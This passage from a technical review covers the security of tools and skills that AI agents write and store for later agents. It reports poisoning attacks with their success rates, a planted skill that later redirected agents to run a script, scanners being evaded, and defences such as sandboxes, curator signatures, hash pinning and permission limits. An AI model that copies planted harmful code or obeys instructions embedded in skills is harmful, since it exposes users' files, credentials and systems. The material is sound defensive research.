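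The attack was tested on AutoSkill and Trace2Skill with three benchmarks, two on sentence meaning and one on programming. Its success rate is the share of questions that the agent answered correctly with an unpoisoned skill and then, with a poisoned one, got wrong in a way that fitted the rule.

| Benchmark | AutoSkill | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| HANS (does one sentence follow from another?) | 73.68% | 71.05% |
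| PAWS (do two sentences mean the same?) | 17.86% | 95.71% |
| DS1000 (programming with tables) | 30.56% | 36.64% |

These results are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The abstract gives only the best of the six, 95.71%. Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with a Qwen model and GPT-5.5, and the rates again varied widely, from 11.90% to 84.00%.

The attacker also had unusually good access. They chose all 15 records that the skill came from, whereas Chen and colleagues' attacker supplied 3 of 30. Someone who can select and annotate everything a system learns from is closer to an insider than to an ordinary user. With only five records, the 95.71% fell to 23.50%. Zhang and colleagues report no test of deleting the records.

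Here is how the three studies of poisoned records compare:

| Study | Attacker's access | Systems | Main result | After deleting the source records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Contributes 3 of 30 session records and can read the skill | SkillClaw, Trace2Skill | Harmful instruction in 91.0% and 61.5% of revised skills | Not tested |
| Ying and colleagues | Gets records into the collection | SkillX, Anything2Skill | Skill judged harmful selected in 56.2% and 89.2% of attack tasks | Success in 8 of 25 tasks, compared with 10 before |
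| Zhang and colleagues | Selects and annotates 15 genuine records | AutoSkill, Trace2Skill | 17.86% to 95.71% of correct answers turned wrong in the main tests | No test reported |

The main results measure different things, so we can't use them to rank the attacks, but Zhang and colleagues tried the other two methods in a pilot study of 36 attempts. Three attempts produced a skill with the complete harmful behaviour, nine produced a skill with part of it, and the systems rejected the other 24. Trace2Skill rejected all nine attempts that used Chen and colleagues' method, although that method had worked in most of Chen and colleagues' own trials on the same system.

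Yet in the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, adapted versions of the same two attacks scored as high as 93.55% and 84.41%. Such wide variation suggests that success depends heavily on the task and on how the researchers set up the attack. A high rate in one of these papers is good evidence that the attack is possible, but not that it would work as often elsewhere.

### Evidence from deployed systems

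None of the four papers reports an attacker causing an agent in a deployed system to write and store a harmful tool. All of their attacks took place in experiments the researchers controlled. Wu and colleagues came closest to real conditions, because their harmful code ran and they repeated the copying test on two coding agents that people use, OpenHands and Claude Code. Both ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro and gave results similar to the original set-up. But the researchers supplied the library and the retrieved tools, and turned off Claude Code's permission requests.

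Attackers already publish harmful skills in places where agents may look for examples. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of 98,380 skills in public marketplaces that found 157 deliberately malicious ones. Attackers wrote those skills themselves, so the audit doesn't show that any agent has copied one into a tool of its own.

Such a case could also be hard to notice. The stored tool would appear under the agent's name, and the skill or session record that led to it might be gone. To find it, an investigator would have to compare the tools agents wrote with the material they had read at the time, which requires records of both.

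## Reviewing a tool before later agents can use it

The best time to review a new tool is at admission, the decision to add it to the registry where later agents can use it. The agent has just written the tool, so the material it worked from is still in the session. Review methods range from a name check that takes milliseconds to a person reading the code, and each misses faults that another can find.

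### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who sees only a tool's name and description knows as little about it as the model that will call it. For `ramp_gate`, the laboratory tool, a full review would cover six things:

| Part | What to check | In `ramp_gate` |
|---|---|---|
| Code | What it does, and within what limits | Steps of at most 10 mV, but no limit on the final voltage |
| Description | Whether it matches the code and gives its conditions | No mention of which electrode the tool is for |
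| Schema | Which values a caller can supply | Any number at all |
| Dependencies | Everything the code relies on, with versions | `math`, `time` and whatever `gate` refers to |
| Permissions | Whether the tool needs them all | Needs one gate, gets the whole notebook |
| Source material | What the agent had read when it wrote the tool | The researcher's warning about sudden jumps |

The source material is the easiest part to leave out of a review because it isn't in the tool. It matters most when an agent has copied code from outside, because a reviewer who can compare `plot_sweep` with `plot_gate_sweep` can ask why they share lines unrelated to plotting.

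Reviewers can't rely on authors to declare what a tool does. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from two public marketplaces. A skill's opening lines can list the tools it uses, but the format treats the listed tools as approved in advance. In at least one major agent, the list removes confirmation prompts without restricting which tools the skill can use. Of the 6,061 skills whose opening lines a program could read, only 770 had such a list, and 457 of those lists (59%) understated what the skill could do. The format also has no checkable way to declare access to passwords.

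Dependencies were in a worse state. Of the 2,871 skills that declared any, 2,830 left at least one without a fixed version, so reviewers couldn't know which code they were approving. These are published skills, and tools that agents write may differ. The company that built the scanner also employs three of the paper's five authors, and no outside party has evaluated the scanner. But the advice Pandey and colleagues draw from these figures doesn't depend on their exact size. They suggest, but haven't built, a system in which an independent assessor works out a tool's permissions from its contents and ties the result to the version inspected.

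### Scanning the code

A static scanner searches code for patterns that match known mistakes, without running the code. This takes seconds. A rule against unpacking archives without checking their file paths would flag `extract_tar_contents`, the tool that could overwrite a computer's user list. Pattern rules would not catch a wrong number, such as a one-volt step in `ramp_gate`.

Wu and colleagues tried four detectors on the harmful tools that agents had written after reading planted ones. The first was a list of the planted tools' names, and the second was Bandit, which scans Python code for security flaws. The other two were small models: Llama Guard, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Prompt Guard, which checks for text meant to take control of a model.

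| Detector | Harmful tools caught | Clean tools wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Name blocklist | 0% | 0% |
| Bandit | 85% | 19% |
| Bandit, after a small change to the code | 7% | 19% |
| Llama Guard | 2% | 7% |
| Prompt Guard | 11% | 43% |

Bandit's 85% detection rate came almost entirely from one rule about one way of contacting a web address. When the researchers replaced the line that triggered this rule with another that did the same job, the rate fell to 7%. In a separate run, the agent based its tools on planted ones that already used a different method, and Bandit caught 10%. It also flagged nearly one in five clean tools, so an operator would soon learn to ignore it. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that malicious skills altered to look different but behave the same got past most static scanners more than 80% of the time.

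A check at storage can also come too late to protect the agent that wrote the tool. Wu and colleagues tried a filter that rejected any new tool matching the pattern of the planted code. It kept every harmful tool out of the library, but in 49 of 153 tasks the code had already run and contacted the attacker's server, because agents try out their tools while working. So the session in which an agent writes a tool needs its own protection, such as an isolated machine with no real passwords on it.

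### Why screening outside tools is not enough

Many registries screen what outsiders submit but not what their own agents submit. Wu and colleagues prove a limit on any defence that examines only outside submissions and the names of the tools that agents call.

A defence that doesn't read the agent's new tool or change the model, its instructions or the rule for storing tools can help only by keeping planted tools out of the library or away from the agent. Once the agent has read a planted tool, the defence doesn't change the chance that the agent copies the harmful part. If the same task were run from that point with and without the defence, and everything else were kept the same, including the model's random choices, the agent would write the same tool both times.

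The proof comes close to restating its assumptions, but an operator can use it to find where a check is missing. Partial screening helps less than one might expect. Cutting the number of planted tools from eight to two lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate only from 41.8% to 21.6%, so a screen that removed three quarters of the planted tools might only halve the rate.

The theorem doesn't apply to scanners that read the agent's own tool, such as Bandit. Bandit's poor result therefore comes from its rules, and a scanner with better rules could do better.

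### A warning in the agent's instructions

Wu and colleagues propose acting earlier, while the agent reads retrieved code. They added a note to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In it, they warn the agent that comments in the code may look like mandatory requirements but are not, and may be a sign of tampering. They also tell the agent not to copy these comments, or the helper functions that come with them, unless the task needs them.

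On the main test, between 20.3% and 41.8% of tasks produced a harmful tool without the note. With the note, the rate fell to 1.8% or less for every model, including on the harder SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and no harmful code contacted the server. The highest rate on any set of tasks was 6.7%, for Devstral, which was one case in a set of 15 tasks that the attacker had targeted. None of the models completed significantly fewer tasks. They copied less harmless code, by up to 11.7 percentage points, which is a small drawback if the library was meant for reuse.

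Shorter and paraphrased versions of the note worked as well, but two versions that only urged caution, without telling the agent to refuse the copied material, left the rate at 30.1% and 31.4%. When the researchers rewrote the planted tools to get around the note, the rate stayed at or below 1.3%. They didn't test an attacker who had the note's exact text and tuned an attack against it.

This is a very good result for a few added lines of text, but a narrow one. The note describes the features of these planted tools that encouraged copying, and it doesn't address agents that write unsafe tools unprompted. It also depends on the model following it every time.

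### Asking a model to judge

A language model can read a tool's code and description together and notice that they disagree, which a pattern scanner can't. It is much more likely to notice if asked to compare them.

Shao and colleagues made 371 samples by inserting malicious code into eight popular software projects from GitHub. They gave each sample to an agent as text and asked it to package the project as a tool. An agent passed the test by refusing. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused one sample (0.27%). Qwen3-235B, the best of the six models, refused 27 (7.28%).

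The researchers then told the agents to assess whether each project was safe and to refuse if it wasn't. Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose to 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. The models could evidently recognise much of the malicious code but hadn't looked for it while doing a different job, which is a reason to have a separate model call do only the review. Even with the warning, Qwen3-235B packaged 115 of the 371 projects. All of the projects were malicious, so the test didn't measure how many safe projects a warned model would also refuse, and the models are now old.

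Scanners that catch most harmful tools usually flag many harmless ones too. In *SkillSentry*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared scanners on SkillTrustBench, a collection of harmful and harmless skills. Four model-based scanners caught 91% to 98% of the harmful skills but also flagged 43% to 54% of the harmless ones. Legitimate tools also read files, use passwords and contact servers, and a scanner that sees only the code has to guess whether the task requires these actions.

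A judge's false alarm rate can vary widely between collections of tools. Skill Vetter, run on the agent OpenClaw, wrongly flagged 49.48% of harmless skills on the SkillTrustBench benchmark but 3.88% on MalSkillBench. An operator can't use either figure to predict how the judge will perform on a registry, and would have to test it on a sample of that registry's tools.

A model may also give different verdicts on the same skill. When Pandey and colleagues repeated 89 of their model-based scans, the verdicts agreed 84% of the time. Most of the changes involved skills near the threshold for suspicion.

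Shao and colleagues also propose, but did not test, a second check at the time of reuse, when a model would assess whether a stored tool suits the new task. This is meant to catch sound tools used in the wrong setting, which no check at admission can rule out.

### Functional tests

A functional test runs the tool on chosen inputs and compares the outcome with the right one. For `ramp_gate`, a reviewer can replace the real electrode with a stand-in that records every voltage it receives:

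```python
class FakeGate:
    def __init__(self):
        self.readings = [0.0]

    def voltage(self, value=None):
        if value is not None:
            self.readings.append(value)
        return self.readings[-1]

def test_step_size():
    global gate
    gate = FakeGate()
    ramp_gate(0.5)
    r = gate.readings
    assert all(abs(b - a) < 0.0101 for a, b in zip(r, r[1:]))
```

The correct tool reaches 0.5 volts in fifty steps of 10 mV and passes, while the version with a one-volt step jumps straight there and fails. The test can run again whenever somebody changes the tool.

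But a test covers only what its author thought of. This one doesn't try 50 volts, so it doesn't reveal that the tool would allow it. If the agent that wrote the tool also writes the tests, it will probably miss the same things in both, such as the hostile path that `extract_tar_contents` doesn't check for. A useful rule is to have a person or a different model supply the awkward inputs.

Functional tests are weakest against deliberate harm because they check whether a tool does its job, not what else it does. `plot_gate_sweep`, for example, would pass such a test because it draws a correct plot.

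### Running the tool in a sandbox

The reviewer runs the tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment where code can't reach real systems or data, and watches for side effects instead of checking the tool's answer.

SkillDetonate, a system built by Ji and colleagues, has an agent carry out a skill inside a sandbox and records what happens at the operating-system level. The agent also follows any new instructions that the skill writes for it during the run. If the skill tries to read a sensitive file, such as a stored key, it receives a harmless marker instead of the contents. SkillDetonate tracks the marker through files, other programs and the model's own text, and reports a violation if marked data goes to an address that isn't on an approved list. It also reports writes outside permitted folders and any program that the skill installs or runs from an untrusted source.

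In a benchmark test, SkillDetonate caught 96.7% of skills with malicious instructions added, some of them disguised, and wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless skills. Without the marker, the system had to treat any contact with a sensitive file or the network as suspicious, and the share of harmless skills it flagged rose to 16.0%.

SkillDetonate caught 87.3% of malicious skills that attackers had published. The researchers left out 81 of 703 because they couldn't reproduce the harmful effect in their sandbox. The static scanner used for comparison did better on these skills in their original form, catching 98.6% against SkillDetonate's 87.6%, so the sandbox is mainly worth using when somebody has tried to hide something. It takes about two and a half minutes per skill, compared with 21 seconds for the scanner, but that is little time for a tool that agents will call for months.

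Most of the misses happened because the agent read the harmful instruction and didn't follow it, so there was nothing to observe. In other cases the skill needed a server or account that the sandbox lacked, or the run exceeded the 15-minute limit. A laboratory's sandbox would lack instruments such as the magnet, so a tool that misbehaves only when a real instrument returns an odd reading would look fine there.

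SkillSentry tries to reduce both problems. It works out from a skill's description what the skill should need, then looks in the code for anything beyond that and designs a task to trigger it. If the code searches for passwords, for example, SkillSentry puts a fake one in the test environment as bait. It then runs the task four times, once for each combination of with or without the skill and with or without the bait. It ignores anything the agent also does without the skill, since the skill can't have caused it. It counts a remaining action as a violation only if the action was completed, traces back to the skill's code and goes beyond what the skill is for.

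SkillSentry caught 99.50% of the skills in a benchmark that contains only harmful ones. On SkillTrustBench, it caught 96.12% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 4.15% of harmless ones, about a tenth as many false alarms as the model judges raised. On MalSkillBench, it caught 94.74% of harmful skills. Skill Vetter caught slightly more, 98.73%, but raised more false alarms. SkillSentry uses a language model to simulate the test environment and another model call to assess the evidence, so these results partly depend on the model used, which was DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the main tests.

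SkillSentry can also return the verdict "unresolved" for a suspicious behaviour that it could not trigger. A registry should hold back any tool with this verdict, because the behaviour could still occur in a later run.

Scanning a tool's code is still useful when the tool is also run in a sandbox, because each method finds problems the other misses. When Pandey and colleagues used both to look for risky features, at least one method flagged 3,339 skills, but both flagged only 978 of them. The scan found unfixed dependencies and instructions that went beyond the task, while the sandbox showed data moving. Some skills contained a set-up script that no instruction mentioned, so the sandbox never ran it. Neither SkillDetonate nor SkillSentry would flag a one-volt step by `ramp_gate`, because that tool is meant to set voltages.

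### What people approve

The best argument for human review is that the reviewer may know things that aren't in the code, such as what the sample can withstand, which customers are in the database, and why nobody should touch the old folder. A physicist reading `ramp_gate`, for example, would object to it. But much depends on whether the reviewer reads the code.

The evidence comes from related tasks, mainly reviewing coding agents' requests to run commands. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners published in 2026, 47.7% of respondents said they believed they read permission requests carefully. This figure is self-reported, so the true share may be lower. 76.6% said they take extra care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee clicked through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes switched the prompts off.

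*Let the Agent Do It?* also cites a 93% user approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval, but reviewers who approve so many get little practice at saying no. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) summarises older research which found that people often don't understand a request even when a program shows it to them, and that they pay less attention to a warning each time it returns.

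*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared each reviewer's earlier and later reviews of agent-written pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers commented less and the queue of waiting changes moved more slowly. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, and the agents' changes hadn't become smaller. Yu and colleagues think reviewers became used to approving as their workload grew. Reviewers may also have learned, rightly, that some agents' code was good, and the study doesn't show that worse code got through. But the drop in comments and the slower queue make habituation the more likely explanation.

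Approval can fail even when the reviewer pays attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the action would do. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets all the code in that file run without the reviewer seeing any of it.

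The same would happen with a dialog containing the question "Register `ramp_gate`?" and the description. The dialog in InstrMCP's documentation displays the full source code, which addresses the second problem but not the first. It also appears in the middle of an experiment, when the researcher wants to continue. Approving a stored tool deserves more care than approving a command, because one approval covers every later call, including calls by agents working for other people.

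### Holding tools until a curator signs them

Wu and colleagues describe a two-level tool library in which a curator decides, outside the authoring agent's session, whether other agents can use a new tool. Agents can retrieve tools only from the upper level, where each entry carries the curator's digital signature and appears in a log that only the curator can extend. New tools from agents go to the lower level, a quarantine that searches exclude. The authoring agent finishes its task, but no other agent sees the tool until the curator promotes it.

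Wu and colleagues prove that later agents have only a negligible chance of retrieving a harmful tool from quarantine, whichever model they use and whatever the tool looks like. This holds if agents can't forge the signature or persuade the curator to sign, and if no tool reaches a model by another route, such as an error message that prints its code. Under these conditions, harmful code can't spread from one agent's tools to another's.

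The quarantine doesn't stop a planted tool that the curator has signed by mistake. Agents can still read it, copy it and run the copy once in their own session. The signature only records that the curator approved the tool, and the proof assumes that nothing leaves quarantine during the period it covers. Once the curator promotes tools, the guarantee no longer applies and safety depends on the curator's error rate, which Wu and colleagues don't analyse.

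The reproduction number *ρ* from the spread experiments gives a rough idea of how good the curator must be. If the curator wrongly promotes a share *e* of harmful tools, each one leads to *e* × *ρ* new ones in the next round instead of *ρ*. With the invented value *ρ* = 1.25, spread dies out on average if the curator catches more than 20% of harmful tools. With *ρ* = 5, the curator must catch more than 80%. Even mediocre review can therefore stop an outbreak, provided its mistakes are independent of each other. They may not be, because copies of the same code look alike, so a curator who misses the first will probably miss the second too.

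The main drawbacks of review are delay and the time it takes the curator. In the Live-SWE-agent tests, agents wrote about 3.3 tools per problem. At that rate, a team whose agents handle 50 problems a day would produce about 164 tools a day, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 27 hours. No curator can keep that up, and one who tries will end up like the reviewer in Yu and colleagues' data. The first remedy is to submit fewer tools, for instance only those that agents have needed several times, since the rest would never be used enough to justify the review.

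Automatic checks can then choose what a person reads, but only if they raise few false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 tools are harmful, an invented figure, and that the scanners do as well as they did for Li, Ying and colleagues on SkillTrustBench:

| Check | Harmful tools caught | False alarms | Time to read everything flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSpector, static | 8 | 281 | 48 hours |
| Cisco's scanner with a model | 10 | 531 | 90 hours |
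| Skill Vetter on Hermes | 10 | 424 | 72 hours |
| SkillSentry | 10 | 41 | 8 hours |

Reading all 1,000 tools would take the curator 167 hours. Even with SkillSentry, about four in five flagged tools would be harmless.

These checks look for malice, so a tool with an honest mistake may never reach the curator. A laboratory should also have a person review every tool that can do something hard to undo, such as setting a voltage, deleting data or paying a bill, even if the scanners flag nothing. A tool that just reads measurements and draws a graph needs only a scan, a sandbox run and a few tests with awkward inputs, as long as it has no network access.

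## Limiting what a stored tool may do and who may call it

When a host program ties a user's approval to a tool's name, an agent can change the tool's code and keep the approval, as happened with the log-compressing tool `tidy_logs`. An operator can prevent this by tying approval to one exact version. The approved version still needs limits on what it may do and which agents may call it.

### Tying approval to one version

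A cryptographic hash identifies a tool's code more reliably than a version number, because a publisher can change the code and still call it version 1.0. A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a 256-bit number from a file's contents, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same number, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

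Suppose a reviewer records the hash of `ramp_gate` and somebody later changes the step from 10 millivolts to one volt. If the server recomputes the hash before the next call, it won't match the recorded one. The mismatch shows that something changed but not whether the change is dangerous, because correcting a spelling mistake in a comment would alter the hash just as completely.

Rosie, a skill installer from Astro, records a hash for each version it installs. If the hash later shows that a version label points to different content, Rosie adds a high-severity warning to its audit log. It doesn't block the update, because the publisher may have replaced the version to fix a security flaw, so the warning helps only if the agent or person who reads the log acts on it.

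Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, applies the idea to an agent's whole set of tools. Each agent has a certificate that identifies its model and lists its tools. The entry for a tool consists of an identifier *s*, a version *v*, a hash *h* and a set of permissions *P*. A program puts the entries in a standard form, so that their order makes no difference, and hashes the list:

*H*(certified) = SHA-256(canonical({(*s*₁, *v*₁, *h*₁, *P*₁), …, (*s*ₙ, *v*ₙ, *h*ₙ, *P*ₙ)})).

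When the agent requests access to something, a verifier computes the same hash for the tools the agent has at that moment. Access is allowed only if

*H*(now) = *H*(certified).

Any change to the agent's tools changes the hash, and the agent then has no access until a person or an organisation authorises the new set. The agent's conversations and memories aren't in the list, so they don't affect the hash.

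This rule is severe for agents that write tools, because every new tool voids the certificate. At the rate seen in the Live-SWE-agent tests, an agent that registered each tool it wrote would lose its access about three times during a single repair. If 20 agents share a registry and one adds a tool, all 20 certificates stop matching, and all 20 agents lose access, even for work that doesn't involve the new tool.

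An operator could quarantine new tools and reissue all the certificates once a night. That would mean 20 new certificates a day, however many tools the agents wrote, but no agent could use another's tool until the next morning. Certifying each tool separately would be less disruptive, since a new tool would leave the other approvals intact. However, two tools that are safe separately can do harm together, and only a certificate for the whole set requires someone to review the set again when a tool is added.

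The rule also has two gaps. First, *h* is the hash of the source code for an open-source tool, but for a closed-source tool it covers only the public description (name, version and interface), so the provider can change the code without changing the hash. Second, a command-line tool that runs any Python code it receives has the same definition whatever the code does, so an agent with such a tool can write and run new programs without voiding its certificate. The rule therefore mainly limits agents that can act only through specific tools.

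Zhou reports that checking a certificate takes about 97 microseconds, so checks add little delay. For agents that write tools, the main burden would be the time people spend authorising each new set, which this figure doesn't include. In trials with chains of 5 to 20 agents, the wider framework, which also verifies models and records interactions, detected seven kinds of attack and raised no false alarms.

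### Signed definitions

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes an extension to MCP that ties approval to each tool separately. The provider writes a definition with the tool's name, description, schema, version and required permissions, and signs it with a private key. The client checks the signature with the matching public key to confirm who signed the definition and that nobody has altered it since.

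The client also stores the version and hash of every definition the user approves. It asks for approval when a tool is new, has a newer version, or has different content under the same version number. If the version is older than the approved one, the client issues a warning or refuses the tool, depending on the operator's policy. A new tool therefore requires one approval and doesn't interrupt work with the others.

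The weak point is again code that the client can't see. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool that a provider changes some weeks after the user approved it, so that it searches for financial documents and uploads them. Their rules require a new version for any change in what a tool does, but a dishonest provider can ignore them. They also suggest that the tool's definition include a hash of its interface contract, which specifies the requests the tool accepts and the form of its answers. But the wallpaper tool could start uploading documents without any change to that contract or its hash. When an agent writes the tool, the operator usually has the source code and can hash that instead.

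The operator must also decide who signs a tool that an agent has written. If the registry's server automatically signs whatever agents submit, a valid signature proves only that the tool came through that server, and even `plot_gate_sweep`, the tool with code copied from an attacker, would have one. If a curator signs each tool after reviewing it, the signature also shows that the tool was reviewed.

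### A skill that changed without changing

In June 2026, the security firm AIR demonstrated a problem that neither method addresses. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR published a skill named `brand-landingpage`, which claimed to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. The firm submitted it to a collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars on GitHub, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram.

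The skill told the agent to get its set-up instructions from an outside web address, which AIR owned and which initially led to Google's real documentation. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a real attacker could have used the same access to read files or reach internal systems.

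Every scanner that AIR tried had passed the skill, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA. The audit record in Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), dated May 2, is independent evidence for one of these results. It rates the skill "SAFE" even though the scanner had detected that the skill relied on outside material and listed external downloads among its findings.

AIR claims that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes this figure to AIR, and nobody outside the firm has confirmed it. AIR was preparing to launch its own skill marketplace, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. The method doesn't depend on the number, and The Hacker News reports that the security company Trail of Bits had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

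A hash of the skill's folder would have been the same before and after the switch. Zhou's certificate would still have matched, and an ETDI client would have found the same signed content and accepted it without a prompt. Both checks would have correctly confirmed that the skill was the one somebody had approved.

AIR's skill came from a public marketplace, but agents can create the same weakness in skills they write themselves. An agent in the laboratory might store a skill that tells later agents to follow the set-up page on a magnet supplier's website. The supplier, or anyone who takes over the site, could change what those agents do by editing the page, without altering the registry.

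### Covering everything a tool depends on

*Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes ClosureBound, which extends a skill's approved version to include everything the skill relies on. This includes its instructions and files, other skills, software packages, tools, models and outside services. ClosureBound arranges these in a graph and computes one hash that covers both the items and the connections between them. It includes the connections because a skill that calls a package through an isolated helper is safer than one that calls the same package directly.

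One example is a skill that pays an invoice. The user approves version 1.3 of the skill, which uses version 2.1 of a helper for bank transfers. The helper then updates itself to version 2.2, which changes the recipient. A check of the skill alone would find nothing wrong, because the skill has not changed.

ClosureBound first checks the skill, its dependencies and the intended payment against what the user authorised, and makes a single-use reservation. Immediately before the payment becomes final, it looks up every dependency again and recomputes the hash. It also translates the request into a standard description of the payer, recipient, currency and amount, which must still match the reservation and fall within the user's authorisation. If anything has changed, it refuses the payment or requires a new authorisation.

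The standard description also stops an agent that can't use the payment tool from getting around the limits by making the same payment through a browser or a command line. ClosureBound applies the same limits to all three, provided it has an adapter that can recognise a payment in each. If ClosureBound can't determine what a command will do, it refuses or confines the command.

ClosureBound could protect against AIR's skill at two points, though Zhu and Wang didn't test this case. If ClosureBound counted the outside page as a dependency, the hash would change when AIR replaced the page, and the old approval would no longer apply. If it missed the page, it could still block the script, because making a web page doesn't require sending the user's address to a stranger. The first protection requires a program to recognise that a sentence in ordinary language refers to something the skill needs,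 and Zhu and Wang state that they don't claim to find every such dependency. The second requires all outgoing data to pass through a check.

A survey of 549 public skills shows that dependencies are hard to find. Of the 526 skills that included extra files, only 21 named every one of those files in the main instructions. In another count, 67 skills linked to files outside their own folder. Dependencies on outside services are even harder to track, because the software behind a web address can change while the address stays the same.

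Zhu and Wang tested ClosureBound on 40 synthetic cases, of which 32 were unsafe, and compared it with simpler sets of checks:

| What the system checks | Unsafe cases allowed, of 32 |
|---|---|
| The skill's own description | 32 |
| A hash of the skill | 26 |
| A hash of the skill and its dependencies, at loading | 20 |
| The effect at the time of use, without the dependencies | 16 |
| Dependencies and effect, but only during preparation | 8 |
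| ClosureBound | 0 |

None of the systems refused any of the eight harmless cases. But Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the program, and each simpler system failed because it lacked a check that some cases were designed to require. The test shows that the program follows its rules and that each rule affects the results. It involved no language model, network or real skill, so it can't show how often ClosureBound would stop an attack or obstruct ordinary work.

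Voiding a tool's approval whenever something it loads changes would certainly obstruct some work. If 30 stored tools use the same plotting library, one update to the library voids 30 approvals. A web page with a changing date or advertisement would void an approval every time somebody loaded it. Zhu and Wang suggest letting users approve a range of versions in advance, which reduces interruptions but lets some code run before anyone has reviewed it. Keeping a local copy of the library or page avoids the problem, because the tool then changes only when the operator replaces the copy.

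### The intersection rule

A fixed version can still have more permissions than it needs. ClosureBound limits them by intersection, which means that an action must be within the user's authorisation and also within the limits set by the current task, the dependencies, the state of the system and the stated purpose. The same principle gives a strict rule for stored tools. A call may use only those permissions that the author has, the caller has and the tool declares that it needs:

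allowed = *P*(author) ∩ *P*(caller) ∩ *N*.

Definer's rights use only the first of these sets, and invoker's rights use only the second. Take again the two laboratory agents, of which A maintains the measurement archive and B writes the weekly report:

*P*(A) = {read runs, write runs, delete runs, read calibration}

*P*(B) = {read runs, write reports, send email}.

Agent A stores three tools, and agent B calls them.

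| Tool | Declared needs *N* | Allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `summarise_run` | {read runs} | {read runs} | Works |
| `correct_run` | {read runs, read calibration, write runs} | {read runs} | Fails at the calibration file |
| `mail_run` | {read runs, send email} | {read runs} | Fails when it tries to send |

The rule works well for `summarise_run`. If A's code also tried to delete the run, the deletion would fail because neither B's permissions nor the tool's declaration allows it. If the code tried to email the data to a stranger, that would fail because A has no permission to send email and sending email isn't in the tool's declaration.

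The author's declaration can't be used to gain access, because intersecting with *N* can only remove permissions. An agent that declares every permission still gets only those in both A and B. If it declares too few, the tool fails and somebody will soon notice. This matters because declarations are often wrong, as Pandey and colleagues found in published skills.

The rule breaks legitimate tools in two ways. It breaks any tool that gives its callers narrow access to something otherwise closed to them, such as a payment tool that keeps a password on its server. `correct_run` fails for this reason, since it exists to do something for B that B may not do alone. `mail_run` fails only because its author may not send email, even though B has both permissions and could do the job with a throwaway script.

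In the case of `mail_run`, the rule also conflicts with advice on safe development. If an agent writes and tests its tools on an isolated machine with no real passwords, as a precaution against copied code, its permissions there are close to none. Taken literally, the rule would block every tool it writes. The author's set must therefore mean the permissions the operator is willing to give this agent's tools, and the operator has to record them separately from the session's permissions. Once a curator has reviewed `mail_run`'s code, the operator could also leave out the author's set and use only *P*(caller) ∩ *N*, because the review replaces trust in the author.

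For `correct_run`, the operator can instead create a small service that reads the calibration file and corrects one run, and define a new permission, "correct runs", to use it. Both agents receive that permission, and the tool declares that it needs only that one. All three sets now contain "correct runs", so the call succeeds, and B still can't read the calibration file or write values of its own choice. The service has the wider access, so a person should review it and agents shouldn't be able to change it.

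Permissions often come with conditions, and intersecting these one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent may set gate 1 to at most 1 volt and gate 2 to at most 0.1 volts. A system that stores separate lists of permitted gates and permitted voltages would let the agent set gate 2 to 1 volt, which nobody authorised. Zhu and Wang avoid such errors by keeping the conditions of each authorisation together and requiring all of them to hold. A limit of this kind would also cap the final voltage in `ramp_gate`.

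### Who may call a tool

The simplest way to limit who can call a tool is to list it only for the agents that should have it. But an agent that has seen the tool's name elsewhere, perhaps in a log or a stored skill, could still request it. The server therefore has to identify the caller on every call and check that it is allowed to use the tool.

In the version of ETDI that uses OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, a tool's definition specifies what authorisation the caller must have. The host program obtains a token for the user and sends it with the call, and the tool checks the token before it runs. Bhatt and colleagues also propose a policy engine, a separate program that approves or refuses each request according to written rules. The rules can depend on the time, the user's role and what the agent has already done. For example, a laboratory could allow `ramp_gate` only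 for agents working for the two people who run the experiment, and only while one of them is logged in.

Agents can also start other agents, which might then call tools on their behalf. Zhou's certificates form a tree with a person or organisation above every agent, and the limits an agent passes on must be at least as strict as its own. The number of further levels of agents allowed must fall at every step, so the chain must end. The verifier checks each agent separately, so two agents with low clearance can't combine their certificates to reach something that requires higher clearance.

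A stored tool with its own password could undo this, because the outside service checks the password and doesn't receive the caller's certificate. To prevent this, the server has to give each tool at least the clearance level of the most sensitive thing it can reach, and compare that level with the calling agent's certificate.

### Limits that depend on the task

A permission that a tool needs for one request may be excessive for another. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a published skill that tracks working hours. When a user asks for a chart of the past week, the skill's instructions also have the agent send the report to somebody on Telegram and collect the computer's network settings and command history. Sending a report would be reasonable if the user had asked for it.

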